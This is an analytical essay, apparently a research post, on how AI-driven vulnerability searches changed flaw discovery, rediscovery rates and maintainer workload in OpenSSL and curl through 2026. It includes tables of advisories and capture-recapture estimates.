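Some real flaws are also harder to find than others. A search might find nearly all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, and a better tool could then let both attackers and defenders find some of the hard ones. The stage that favors attackers could therefore return with each generation of tools, as Schneier fears.

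### OpenSSL from September 2025 to November 2026

The table below groups OpenSSL's flaws by the day the project announced them. Most of the data comes from OpenSSL's list for version 3.5. That list leaves out flaws that affect only other versions, so the spring and summer rows also use OpenSSL's list for version 3.6 and two advisories, OpenSSL (2026) for June 9 and Mraz (2026) for August 25. The age columns separate flaws already present in version 1.1.1 or earlier from flaws that OpenSSL traces only to version 3.0 or later. Flaws in the first group date from 2018 at the latest.

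| Announced | Flaws | Severity | In 1.1.1 or earlier | Only in 3.0 or later | AISLE among the finders | Other finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| January 27, 2026 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 7 | 5 | 12 | Metadust |
| March 13 | 1 | 1 Low | 0 | 1 | 0 | Viktor Dukhovni |
| April 7 | 7 | 1 Moderate, 6 Low | 4 | 3 | 5 | Red Hat, Anthropic, Tencent, others |
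| June 9 | 18 | 1 High, 5 Moderate, 12 Low | 5 | 13 | 2 | Anthropic (7), Calif.io with Claude (the High flaw), others |
| August 13 | 1 | 1 Low | 0 | 1 | 0 | Trail of Bits |
| August 25 | 9 | 3 Moderate, 6 Low | 2 | 7 | 0 | Trail of Bits (4), Amazon, Red Hat, others |
| September 29 | 13 | 1 High, 12 Low | 5 | 8 | 1 | Laurent Gaffie (the High flaw), Nvidia, others |
| November 10 | 5 | 5 Low | 1 | 4 | 0 | Trail of Bits, Rochester Institute of Technology, others |
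| November 17 | 3 | 3 Low | 1 | 2 | 0 | Trail of Bits, Gaffie, Bhabani Sankar Das |
| Total | 72 | 3 High, 12 Moderate, 57 Low | 26 | 46 | 23 | |

The later rows may still omit a few flaws. For example, AhnLab's *OpenSSL Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-54876)* describes a memory leak that affects only versions 3.6 and 4.0.

OpenSSL announced 69 of these flaws in 2026, more than the 66 that people reported in the sixteen years or so before Heartbleed. The library was clearly not close to running out of flaws in January.

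The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the stock of flaws the January release removed. OpenSSL announced 57 of the flaws after that release, and 56 of them affect versions already out in January. The other affects only version 4.0, which came out in the spring. So at least 68 flaws were in released code on January 27, and OpenSSL fixed 12 of them that day, or 18 percent. The true share is probably lower, and the estimate will fall as people find more of the old flaws.

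This puts AISLE's chance of finding a given flaw at about 0.18 or less, well short of the point at which defense wins in the 20-flaw example. An attacker with an equally good system, searching independently, would have found about 12 flaws. Roughly ten of those would have remained unfixed after the January release if there were 68 flaws in all, and closer to 12 if there were many more. These estimates of unfixed flaws would be far too high if the attacker's system tended to find the same flaws as AISLE's.

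### Old flaws and new code

Only old code can run out of flaws, because developers keep adding new code that can contain more. The total number of flaws could therefore stay high even while developers were fixing all those in code written before 2018.

From September 2025 through April 2026, OpenSSL announced 12 flaws that were already in version 1.1.1 or earlier. From June through November it announced 14. The number of flaws present only in version 3.0 or later rose from 11 to 35, so nearly all of the increase came from newer code. Of those 35 flaws, 13 were in QUIC and six in the code for CMP, a protocol for requesting and managing certificates.

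This is compatible with the old code having partly run out of flaws. Many more people searched in the second period and found only about as many old flaws as before, so they may have found fewer per hour of searching. But nobody recorded the hours, and searchers may have preferred newer features that fewer people had examined.

The most serious old flaws are evidence against the idea that the old code is nearly clean. January's High flaw first appeared in version 3.0, but the two High flaws since then both affect version 1.0.2. Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io, working with Claude and Anthropic, reported the first of these on April 27. A signed PKCS#7 message with an empty list of algorithms could make OpenSSL release memory that the calling program was still using, which could crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code. A few months earlier, AISLE had found a Low flaw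 that also involved the checking of PKCS#7 signatures.

Laurent Gaffie found the second, which OpenSSL announced on September 29. It was in DTLS, the version of TLS for network traffic that may arrive out of order. If OpenSSL was partway through sending one message when a timer made it resend an earlier one, it could start reading from the wrong position and send whatever lay in memory beyond the message. Like Heartbleed, the flaw could reveal memory to the other side, but unlike Heartbleed, it required an interrupted write.

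Several flaws also turned up close to earlier ones. In September 2025 OpenSSL fixed a flaw AISLE had found in the step that unwraps the key of a password-protected CMS message. In June 2026 it fixed another error in that step, which Das had reported in May. Both affect version 1.0.2, so the second flaw was already there when AISLE and OpenSSL's developers were working on the first. A year after fixing the timing flaw that AISLE found in SM2, OpenSSL announced three more that affect it. If flaws were sparse, finding so many close together would be surprising, although people also tend to look near a flaw once it is announced.

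Finding a flaw doesn't always remove it, either. In June, OpenSSL corrected a weakness in how newer versions decrypt messages with RSA keys, but left related weaknesses in version 3.0 and earlier. A proper fix would have changed how RSA decryption behaves, and OpenSSL considered that not feasible for versions it had promised to keep stable.

The share of flaws rated Moderate or High fell from six of 18 in June to one of 13 in September and none of eight in November. The worst flaws may be running out, but the fall could also reflect changes in how OpenSSL rates and announces flaws. OpenSSL revised its severity levels in June, and its new policy of announcing Low flaws early would produce an all-Low list in November even if several serious flaws were waiting for a release.

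### AISLE's falling share

AISLE found all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL announced in January and 5 of the 7 announced in April, but only 2 of the 18 announced in June and 1 of the 31 announced from August on.

AISLE's reports may have dropped off because its system had already found most of what it could find in OpenSSL. AISLE may also have spent more of its effort on other projects, or its tool may now catch some flaws before release, so that they never appear in the table. Public information doesn't show how much each of these contributed. More flaws kept turning up in OpenSSL after AISLE's reports dropped off.

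The records of the other finders suggest why. In 2024, Trail of Bits's auditors reported nothing in libcrypto that warranted a CVE. Since August 2026, the firm has helped find nine OpenSSL flaws, at least two of which were in libcrypto at the time of the audit. Mraz says the firm found two of the nine with OpenAI. Gaynor, who criticized OpenSSL's engineering in January, reported seven of the June flaws while at Anthropic. Das, whose credits list no employer, helped find ten flaws between June and November.

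Because so many new people are searching for flaws, a rise in the number found is weak evidence of whether the number remaining is growing or shrinking. If one person finds 12 flaws in a year and 30 people find 50 the next, the code base may well have fewer flaws than before, but it had more than the first person found.

### From one flaw to 35 in curl

Several AI tools searched curl's code in turn, and Stenberg said publicly when they found nothing. Curl is therefore a better test than OpenSSL of what happens after a search finds nothing.

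The number of reports was already rising in the spring. In his *Daniel's week* letter of April 18, Stenberg (2026) described a "high volume high quality flood" of security reports, most of them made with AI. That Friday he had briefly confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, but then decided it was an ordinary bug.

On May 11 he announced that Mythos had found one flaw in a search of 176,000 lines of C code, according to AISLE (2026). Other researchers took the low count as a challenge, though it could have meant that curl was nearly clean. AISLE (2026) writes that the announcement "unleashed a wave of research", and curl's June release set a record for vulnerabilities. AISLE found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl.

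By August, new flaws seemed to have run out again. On August 24, nine days before the next release, Stenberg wrote that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for it. The tools Mythos and Zeropath found no more, and the list in OpenAI's code-scanning tool, Codex Security, was empty.

AISLE then ran its system on curl. The next day Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29, counting reports that had not yet been confirmed as vulnerabilities. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, curl's security team accepted six of the 29 as CVEs within days. All six were Low severity. By August 28 the number of CVEs awaiting release had risen from three to ten, so at least one of the seven additions came from someone other than AISLE. Stenberg (2026), in *25 years on Apple computers*, lists all ten with the September release, nine in curl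 and its library and one in wcurl, a companion download tool.

AISLE (2026) says that only one of its findings was a false positive, which suggests that most of the other reports were real bugs with little effect on security.

On October 7 Stenberg had 22 more vulnerabilities pending, and the project moved its release forward by a few weeks because one of them was "a rather significant flaw". *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) does not name the finder of that flaw. The project published 24 vulnerabilities on October 14, and AISLE (2026) counts 18 of them as its own. Those 18 came from an audit AISLE did after improving its product in late summer. AISLE has said elsewhere that the audit produced 24 CVEs, which is consistent if that total includes the six from August.

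Stenberg (2026) confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* that the 18 brought AISLE's total in curl to 35, more than any other person or group has found there. By AISLE's figures, it found five before June, six in June, six in August and 18 in October. The later searches found more flaws than the early ones, apparently because the tool had improved. They should have found fewer if the early searches had been using up the supply.

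### Reading an empty result

When a tool finds no more flaws in a code base, there may still be flaws it could not find the way it was run. The empty result is better evidence that few flaws remain if the tool is good at finding the kinds that might be left.

If ten flaws are left and a tool has a 50 percent chance of finding each, the chance that it finds none is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 percent, so an empty list would be strong evidence that fewer than ten remain. If the tool has only a 5 percent chance of finding each, it will find none about 60 percent of the time, so an empty list would be very weak evidence.

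After repeated use, a tool is likely to be in the second situation, because its users have already fixed the flaws it finds easily and those left are mostly hard for it to find. Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no *more*. That August result suggests that curl had few flaws left of the kinds Mythos could detect, which is useful to know if attackers are using similar models. It was weak evidence about other kinds of flaws, as the next four days showed.

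AISLE concludes that "cybersecurity capability is jagged", meaning that one system can do well where a more powerful model does badly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same with AISLE's reports there. The August comparison supports this, though it was not a controlled test, because AISLE's engineers ran their own system while the curl project used Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Stenberg also credits "a team of skilled humans" at AISLE with backing up its findings, so the six CVEs don't measure the software alone.

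The best evidence that a code base is running out of flaws would be a series of strong, different tools finding fewer and fewer in its old code while people kept searching as hard as before. In curl, each time the flaws seemed to have run out, someone found more with another tool or a better version of the same one.

### More searching and fewer places to search

When Stenberg (2026) wrote a post on the choice of programming language, he had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl in 2026, roughly a third of all those the project has ever fixed. Stenberg says that people and AI systems search curl every day, and that the project can't tell how many there are or who they are. The number of searchers keeps growing, so the high count of vulnerabilities doesn't show that curl's code suddenly got worse. Early on November 5, curl received its first automated message from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic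 service that repeatedly checks important open-source projects (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

Maintainers can also reduce the number of flaws without finding them one by one, for example by rewriting code in a memory-safe language. Stenberg estimates that this would have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws.

Another is to delete code, as Google did with BoringSSL. The September release of curl dropped TLS-SRP, a way of logging in with a password during the TLS handshake, and the project plans to remove several other features, including the old Microsoft protocols NTLM and SMB. But the release also added experimental support for signing web messages and a new option for Apple's networking software, and any new feature can bring new flaws.

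It is harder to tell how fast new flaws enter OpenSSL. Through June, the only announced flaw confined to version 4.0 was an error in checking email addresses, but that version had been out for only about two months. The High-severity flaw in CMS took about four years to find, so it is too early to say that OpenSSL's newest code has fewer flaws.

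## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

AISLE's fixes hurt an attacker only if they removed flaws the attacker had found or would soon have found. Security researchers call it rediscovery, or a bug collision, when two parties independently find the same flaw. Suppose an attacker holds ten OpenSSL flaws and defenders fix 18 percent of all the flaws in the library, roughly the most the January release could have removed. The attacker loses about two of the ten if the two sides' finds overlap only by chance, but might lose six or seven if both sides tend to find the same flaws.

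Frequent rediscovery therefore supports the view that AI favors defenders, while rare rediscovery suggests that attackers keep their own stock of flaws whatever defenders do. But frequent rediscovery also makes an attacker more likely to find a flaw while the maintainers are still working on the fix.

### Two estimates from 2017

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days dating from 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of them other people had since found and made public. After a year, about 5.7 percent of a given stock had become public, according to CyberScoop. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40 percent. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years* gives the average time between private discovery and public disclosure as 6.9 years.

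At a steady 5.7 percent a year, about 56 percent of a stock of flaws would be public after 14 years, not 40 percent. Flaws that survive their first few years may be harder to find than the rest. Many of the flaws also probably joined the collection partway through the period, leaving others less time to find them.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used public records, including those for Android and the Chrome browser, to count how often a second party had found the same flaw. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017) reports that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 percent of the flaws within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9 percent within 60 days, 20 percent within 90 and just over 21 percent within 120. The rise may slow because a flaw has usually been fixed by then, so nobody has a reason to report it again.

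The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, mainly because they measure different things:

- RAND's flaws came from people who wanted to keep them secret. Such people have reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues' flaws came from people who reported them, often in products that many researchers search.
- RAND counted a collision only if the flaw became public. If a second attacker found the same flaw and also kept it secret, RAND had no way to know. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to the maintainers.
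- Every flaw in the public records had at least one finder willing to report it. A flaw that only attackers ever find cannot appear there.

RAND's figure is the better guide to how fast a secret stockpile of flaws shrinks, but the figure from public records is more useful for estimating how often two defenders will find the same flaw. Neither was measured with AI searching the code, so both now serve mainly as baselines.

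### Repeated reports in OpenSSL

OpenSSL's advisories name everyone who reported a flaw before the fix, usually with the date, which makes it possible to count flaws with more than one finder, much as Herr and colleagues did. Only one of the twelve flaws disclosed in January, CVE-2025-11187, had a second finder. Fort reported it on September 11, 2025, and Hamza of Metadust reported it 33 days later.

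By April, repeated reports were common. The credits in the April 7 advisory from OpenSSL (2026) are as follows:

| Flaw | AISLE's report | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28386 | January 6 | Anthropic, March 10 |
| CVE-2026-28387 | January 8 | None |
| CVE-2026-28388 | January 8 | None |
| CVE-2026-28389 | March 30 | Praetorian, February 13; Daniel Rhea, February 25; Seoul National University, March 15; Muhammad Daffa, March 26; Tencent, March 27 |
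| CVE-2026-28390 | March 30 | Muhammad Daffa, March 26; Tencent, March 27; Chanho Kim, March 31 |
| CVE-2026-31789 | None | Xint.io, February 16 |
| CVE-2026-31790 | None | Red Hat, February 23 |

AISLE reported one of the three shared flaws 63 days before anyone else. It was the third of four to report another, and the last of six to report the remaining one, 45 days after Praetorian. AISLE's research team described all three as "simultaneously reported", which is fair only for CVE-2026-28390.

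That flaw had been in the code since version 1.0.2 or earlier, so for more than a decade, before four parties reported it within six days. This would be very unlikely if each had found it at a random time. They may have been using similar new tools, or something public, such as a change to nearby code, may have led them all to examine the same part of the code.

Repeated reports stayed common through the summer:

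| Release | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| April 7 | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| June 9 | 18 | 6 (33%) |
| August 25 | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Across the last three releases, 13 of the 34 flaws (38 percent) had more than one finder. This is about twice the rate Herr and colleagues found, even though most of these flaws were open to a second report for a few months at most.

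Some of the shared flaws closely resemble one another. In CVE-2026-28389 and CVE-2026-28390, OpenSSL tried to read an optional part of a CMS message without checking that it was there. In June, OpenSSL fixed the same mistake in its code for password-encrypted messages. Four parties had reported that flaw between April 20 and May 18, after the April advisory had made the pattern public, so the advisory may have helped them find it.

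Over the four releases, Moderate flaws were more likely than Low ones to have more than one finder (six of ten, compared with eight of 34). That is mildly encouraging for defenders, because attackers also prefer the more serious flaws. Neither of the two High flaws had a second finder, but two cases are too few to show anything.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Researchers can also use the overlap between searchers' findings to estimate how many flaws exist, by a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

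For software, let n<sub>1</sub> be the number of flaws one searcher found, n<sub>2</sub> the number another found, and m the number both found. The share of the second searcher's flaws that the first also found, m / n<sub>2</sub>, is an estimate of the share of all N flaws that the first found, n<sub>1</sub> / N. Setting the two equal gives

N ≈ n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

In April, AISLE found five of the seven flaws and everyone else together found five, of which three were found by both. A capture-recapture estimate puts the total at 5 × 5 / 3, or about 8 flaws, so only about one would have remained undiscovered in OpenSSL.

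This was badly wrong. OpenSSL has since announced 48 more flaws that were already in released code that day. People had already reported nine of them to OpenSSL by April 7, but it did not publish them until June.

The answer also changes a great deal with the choice of what to count:

| Reports counted | First searcher | Second searcher | Found by both | Estimate of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the April 7 advisory | AISLE, 5 | Everyone else, 5 | 3 | 8 |
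| The same, plus a flaw announced in March and fixed in the same release | AISLE, 5 | Everyone else, 6 | 3 | 10 |
| April and June flaws that someone had reported by April 7 | AISLE, 7 | Everyone else, 13 | 4 | 23 |
| All April and June flaws credited to AISLE or to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic | AISLE, 7 | Gaynor, 8 | 1 | 56 |

Viktor Dukhovni reported the March flaw from inside the project on February 16, as Mraz announced at the time. The last estimate is close to the number of flaws now known, but mostly by luck, because it depends on a single shared flaw. With two shared flaws, it would have been 28.

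The method works only if the two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither condition holds here. If searchers use similar models, or if some flaws are much easier to find than others, the searches overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate comes out too low. This is the most likely reason the April figure was so far off.

Timing can push the estimate the other way. Gaynor sent seven of his eight reports on April 16 and 17. By then OpenSSL had already fixed four of AISLE's seven flaws, none of which he had reported. The advisory does not show whether he would otherwise have found them. Every row of the table includes only flaws that OpenSSL accepted and gave a CVE.

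January's data give no useful estimate. AISLE found twelve flaws, and the only other finder, Hamza, found one of the same twelve. The formula gives 12 × 1 / 1 = 12, which would mean that AISLE had found every flaw in OpenSSL. But it would give 12 however many flaws remained, as long as Hamza's one report matched one of AISLE's. If Hamza had instead reported a flaw that AISLE had missed, m would have been zero and the formula would have given no answer.

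### Whether similar models find similar flaws

Many people who search for flaws use the same few leading AI models. If a model tends to detect certain kinds of mistakes, people who run it on the same code should find many of the same flaws. Defenders who run the model first could therefore fix many of the flaws that an attacker using it would find.

The jump in repeated reports after January fits this idea. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* notes that AI may have found many of the June flaws. However, many more people were searching OpenSSL by then, which would produce more repeats even if they all used different methods. The advisories rarely state what tools a finder used, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

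The best comparison between two AI searches shows little overlap. AISLE and Gaynor together reported 14 different OpenSSL flaws in the April and June releases, but they had only one in common. Fort guesses that Gaynor was using Mythos. Five of Gaynor's seven June flaws had no other finder.

Other projects offer similar hints. In curl, AISLE found six accepted flaws within days of Mythos and two other tools finding none. AISLE also reports that a system Fort built found real flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD after Mythos had scanned them. These cases come partly from AISLE's publicity, and AISLE would have had less reason to publicize a search that found only what Mythos had found.

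Fort warned against drawing "sweeping conclusions from a single co-discovery" when he described the flaw that both AISLE and Anthropic found. He still thought AISLE's 63-day lead was consistent with his view that the system around a model matters more than the model. The lead is weak evidence because it depends on when each team began searching that part of the code. By the same reasoning, Praetorian's 45-day lead over AISLE on another flaw would mean that Praetorian had the better system.

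An attacker has to worry about any defender finding the flaw, not just one particular defender. Suppose 30 teams search a library and each has a 5 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79 percent. If all 30 use the same model in the same way and find exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at 5 percent.

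Defenders do best when they use many different tools and the attacker uses one of them. But a careful attacker could run the popular tools on a library, set aside whatever those tools find, and keep only the flaws that took some other method to discover. The high rate of repeated reports in OpenSSL would then be little evidence of whether defenders would find the flaws that attacker kept.

### A gap of weeks and the time a fix takes

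Fourteen flaws in the four releases had more than one finder. The gap between the first and second reports ranged from one day to 63 days, with a median of 13. The median time from the first report to the fix was about 65 days.

The second finders all reported their flaws to OpenSSL. If they had been attackers, they would typically have had about 39 days to use the flaw before a fix existed. Hamza would have had 105 days with the Moderate flaw from January, and Gaynor would have had 28 days with the flaw that AISLE had reported first. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*, an article on the RAND study, notes that most of the exploits took less than a month to build. A capable attacker would therefore have had time to build and use an exploit for many of the 14 flaws, although most of these flaws could do little more than crash a program.

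The 13-day figure makes rediscovery look faster than it is. A second report can only appear in the advisory if it arrives before the fix, so the figure leaves out anyone who would have found the flaw six months later. But early reports are the ones that matter for judging the risk during the private stage.

The delay has ordinary causes. Fort describes how developers had to prepare fixes for the three flaws of September 2025 on seven branches of OpenSSL and release them together. Waiting lets every user get the fix on the same day, and it added little risk when rediscovery was rare. If someone else now finds more than a third of flaws within months, a faster release protects more users, even if it means more frequent updates.

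A second finder can also make a flaw public without meaning any harm. Tim Becker of Xint.io privately reported CVE-2026-84783, which affects only OpenSSL 4.0, on August 27, 2026. Four days later, someone using the name aydinmercan independently described it in a public report, according to the OpenSSL text that stack.watch reproduces. The flaw could let a stranger crash certain programs that handle several connections at once. OpenSSL released the fix on September 29, so attackers could read about the flaw for 29 days before users had an official fix.

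In August Mraz listed another flaw, which three finders had reported over seven weeks. Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported it on June 25, Brandon Luo on July 22, and TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative on August 14, eleven days before the fix. Each later report was a sign that the flaw was getting harder to keep secret, and maintainers could use such signs to decide which fixes to release early.

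### Secret stocks held by states

The rate of rediscovery affects whether it makes sense for an intelligence agency to keep a flaw secret. The agency can use the flaw for spying, but leaves its own country's computers exposed if someone else finds it. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh whether to tell the software's maker.

The two 2017 studies supported opposite conclusions about whether the government should keep flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reasoned that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share one. RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent supports keeping flaws secret. Herr and colleagues combined their higher rate with an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency was using. They concluded that rediscovery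 of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That upper limit depends on a guess, because the number of flaws the agency was using is secret.

An agency with 100 secret flaws still has about 75 after five years if it loses 5.7 percent of them a year, the rate RAND estimated from data that end in 2016, but only about 33 if it loses 20 percent a year. The OpenSSL share of 38 percent is not a yearly loss rate for secret flaws, because it covers only reported flaws. But RAND's rate is probably too low now for software like OpenSSL, because many more people are searching for flaws.

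This strengthens the case for disclosure, since a secret flaw in a popular library is less valuable and more dangerous to keep. It may also lead some agencies to use flaws sooner, before someone else reports them. And agencies can replace the flaws they lose by running their own AI searches.

The loss will also be uneven. Dozens of teams now search OpenSSL and curl, and a flaw that current tools can find there is unlikely to stay secret for 6.9 years. Far fewer people search the private code in a telephone exchange or a factory controller, and most researchers can't easily get a copy. An agency that wants the flaws it finds to stay secret has good reason to look there.

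## Whether maintainers can keep up with the reports

When several people find the same flaw within weeks of each other, a slow fix leaves users exposed to whoever finds it next. Fort's case for defenders assumes that fixes will keep pace, because he thinks repair scales more easily than discovery. But in the same article he warns that even good reports create work, and that maintainers could burn out if discovery grew much faster than the number of people handling the results. He compares this to Baumol's cost disease, the economic idea that when some tasks become cheap, the tasks that still need people make up a growing share of the total cost.

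### The work each report causes

A maintainer first has to reproduce the problem, and AI has made this easier. Stenberg (2026) notes in *ignore the slop* that reports to curl now often include a good test program that triggers the flaw, and that writing one used to be one of the harder parts of a reporter's work.

Next, the maintainer has to decide whether the bug is a security problem and how serious it is. AI tools are still bad at this, as are many human reporters. OpenSSL's executive director, Caswell (2026), adds in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that showing a bug can't be exploited is often harder than showing it can. A report that turns out not to describe a vulnerability may therefore take more expert time than one that does.

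If the flaw is real, someone writes a fix and someone else reviews it. The developers work out which versions are affected, adapt the fix to each affected version they still support, write an advisory, and coordinate the announcement with the finder and operating system makers.

In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing each issue takes hours to days, but that the fix is usually quick once his team has confirmed the flaw. So Fort is partly right, because correcting the code isn't usually the slow part. Maintainers spend more time judging reports, and they have to judge every one, including those that turn out to be wrong.

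The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. According to Caswell, the project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the twelve months to October 2026, and 43 of them led to a published CVE. If each report took four hours to handle, 400 would keep one person busy for a year. If each took two working days, the project would need four people to handle 400 a year and eight to handle 70 a month.

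### Seven versions of OpenSSL

In January, OpenSSL had to fix twelve flaws across seven version lines. heise's *OpenSSL* lists five corrected versions for the public, from 3.0.19 to 3.6.1, and two older ones for customers with premium support. Every flaw affected at least two lines, and three affected all seven. If each affected line counts separately, the twelve flaws needed 63 repairs. Developers can often reuse a fix with little editing, but they still have to test it on each line, and the older code can differ a good deal from the new.

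AISLE's five fixes, all for flaws rated Low, covered 28 of the 63 repairs. By Fort's count, it had supplied fixes for ten of its first twenty CVEs by April. This is a large contribution from a company outside the project, but it shortened only the step of writing the fix, and only for half of the flaws. OpenSSL's developers still had to review each patch and do the rest of the work.

Patches from other AI tools have been less useful to curl. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sent the project a batch of findings in November. Some of the patches were almost exactly right, but Stenberg says that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

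AI saves maintainers more work when it catches a mistake before release, as AISLE's analyzer does on proposed OpenSSL changes. The mistake then exists only in the proposed change, so nobody has to repair older versions, write an advisory or keep the flaw secret. AISLE caught one such mistake in OpenSSL's RSA encryption code, which would have used memory after freeing it. Stenberg finds that such tools often notice another problem or two in a complicated change after people have finished reviewing it, though he still considers human review much better. Checking proposed changes doesn't reduce the work of fixing flaws in versions already released.

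### Curl before and after March 2026

Curl began paying for reported flaws in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that payments would stop on January 31, 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". He later showed slides that included a worthless report describing a function that didn't exist, a crash that didn't happen and an invented debugging session.

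Curl was also getting useful AI reports by then. In the autumn of 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with a tool called ZeroPath. Curl's developers merged about 50 fixes from it. The rest were false alarms, or problems the developers considered too minor to fix or didn't quite agree with. So even with a good list, they rejected about three items for each one they fixed.

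When curl stopped paying for reports, it also moved them from HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16 percent proved to be real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before worthless reports surged. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, so the end of curl's payments was probably not the main cause of the change. Better AI models are a more likely cause.

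Maintainers can't dismiss good reports as easily as bad ones. By about May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About the same share as before described real vulnerabilities, so curl had four to five times as many fixes and advisories to write. Another 43 percent or so of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports.

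Curl's maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. They went back to reviewing neglected changes, and no emergency came up. But the pause didn't stop people finding flaws, and in October curl received about ten new reports a day for roughly a week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, ten reports a day are 40 hours of work a day, so keeping up would take five people working full time.

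On October 26 the project began handling Low and Medium severity flaws in public. Only High and Critical ones stay private, and more than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below High. Stenberg expects each report to take as much work as before, but hopes more people will share it. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but says he saw no way to avoid this.

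The project can't ignore minor flaws, because another body can assign a CVE on appeal if curl refuses one. It has instead gradually tightened its standard for rating a flaw as a Low-severity vulnerability. In November, under this stricter standard, curl's developers assessed 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner. They accepted five, all as Low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

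Ignoring AI reports would have been worse. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find the most serious curl flaw in years, in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2. A malicious server could crash curl and, under conditions Stenberg considers extremely difficult to meet, run its own code. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, so users had a fix after 29 days.

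### What other projects have tried

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said its security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week as worthless AI reports arrived (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. In April, Tarreau's *Documentation* (2026) proposed written rules on which bugs people need not report privately and what an AI-assisted report must contain.

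wolfSSL, another encryption library, went through the same change. According to wolfSSL (2026), one release in the fall of 2025 fixed eight CVEs, and one the following spring fixed 22, of which one was Critical and ten were High. That one release had more CVEs than an entire earlier year.

Other projects have tried to filter reports. OpenSSL now asks people to report one issue per email, a change Mráz made in June. CSO Online (2026) reports that Google's reward program for open-source flaws began requiring stronger proof for some reports, such as a patch the project has already accepted. Some projects ban AI-generated content, but these bans now shut out most security reports. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, stopped forwarding reports to the issue trackers of such projects because the overwhelming majority contained AI text. Instead, GNOME closes each report and tells the maintainers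 that it exists.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe outside reports special treatment, because they can run the same AI themselves and sorting its output takes about as much effort as sorting an inbox. Running the AI themselves would at least let maintainers choose when to do the work. But an outsider reported curl's worst flaw in years even though the project already used several AI tools, so outside reports still seem worth reading.

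### The backlog from Anthropic's search

Anthropic's search of open-source software with Mythos and other models gives the best public figures on what happens to AI-found flaws after discovery. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, has a copy of the count from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
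| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed about three of the flaws a day, while Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day. At the maintainers' pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take nearly four years.

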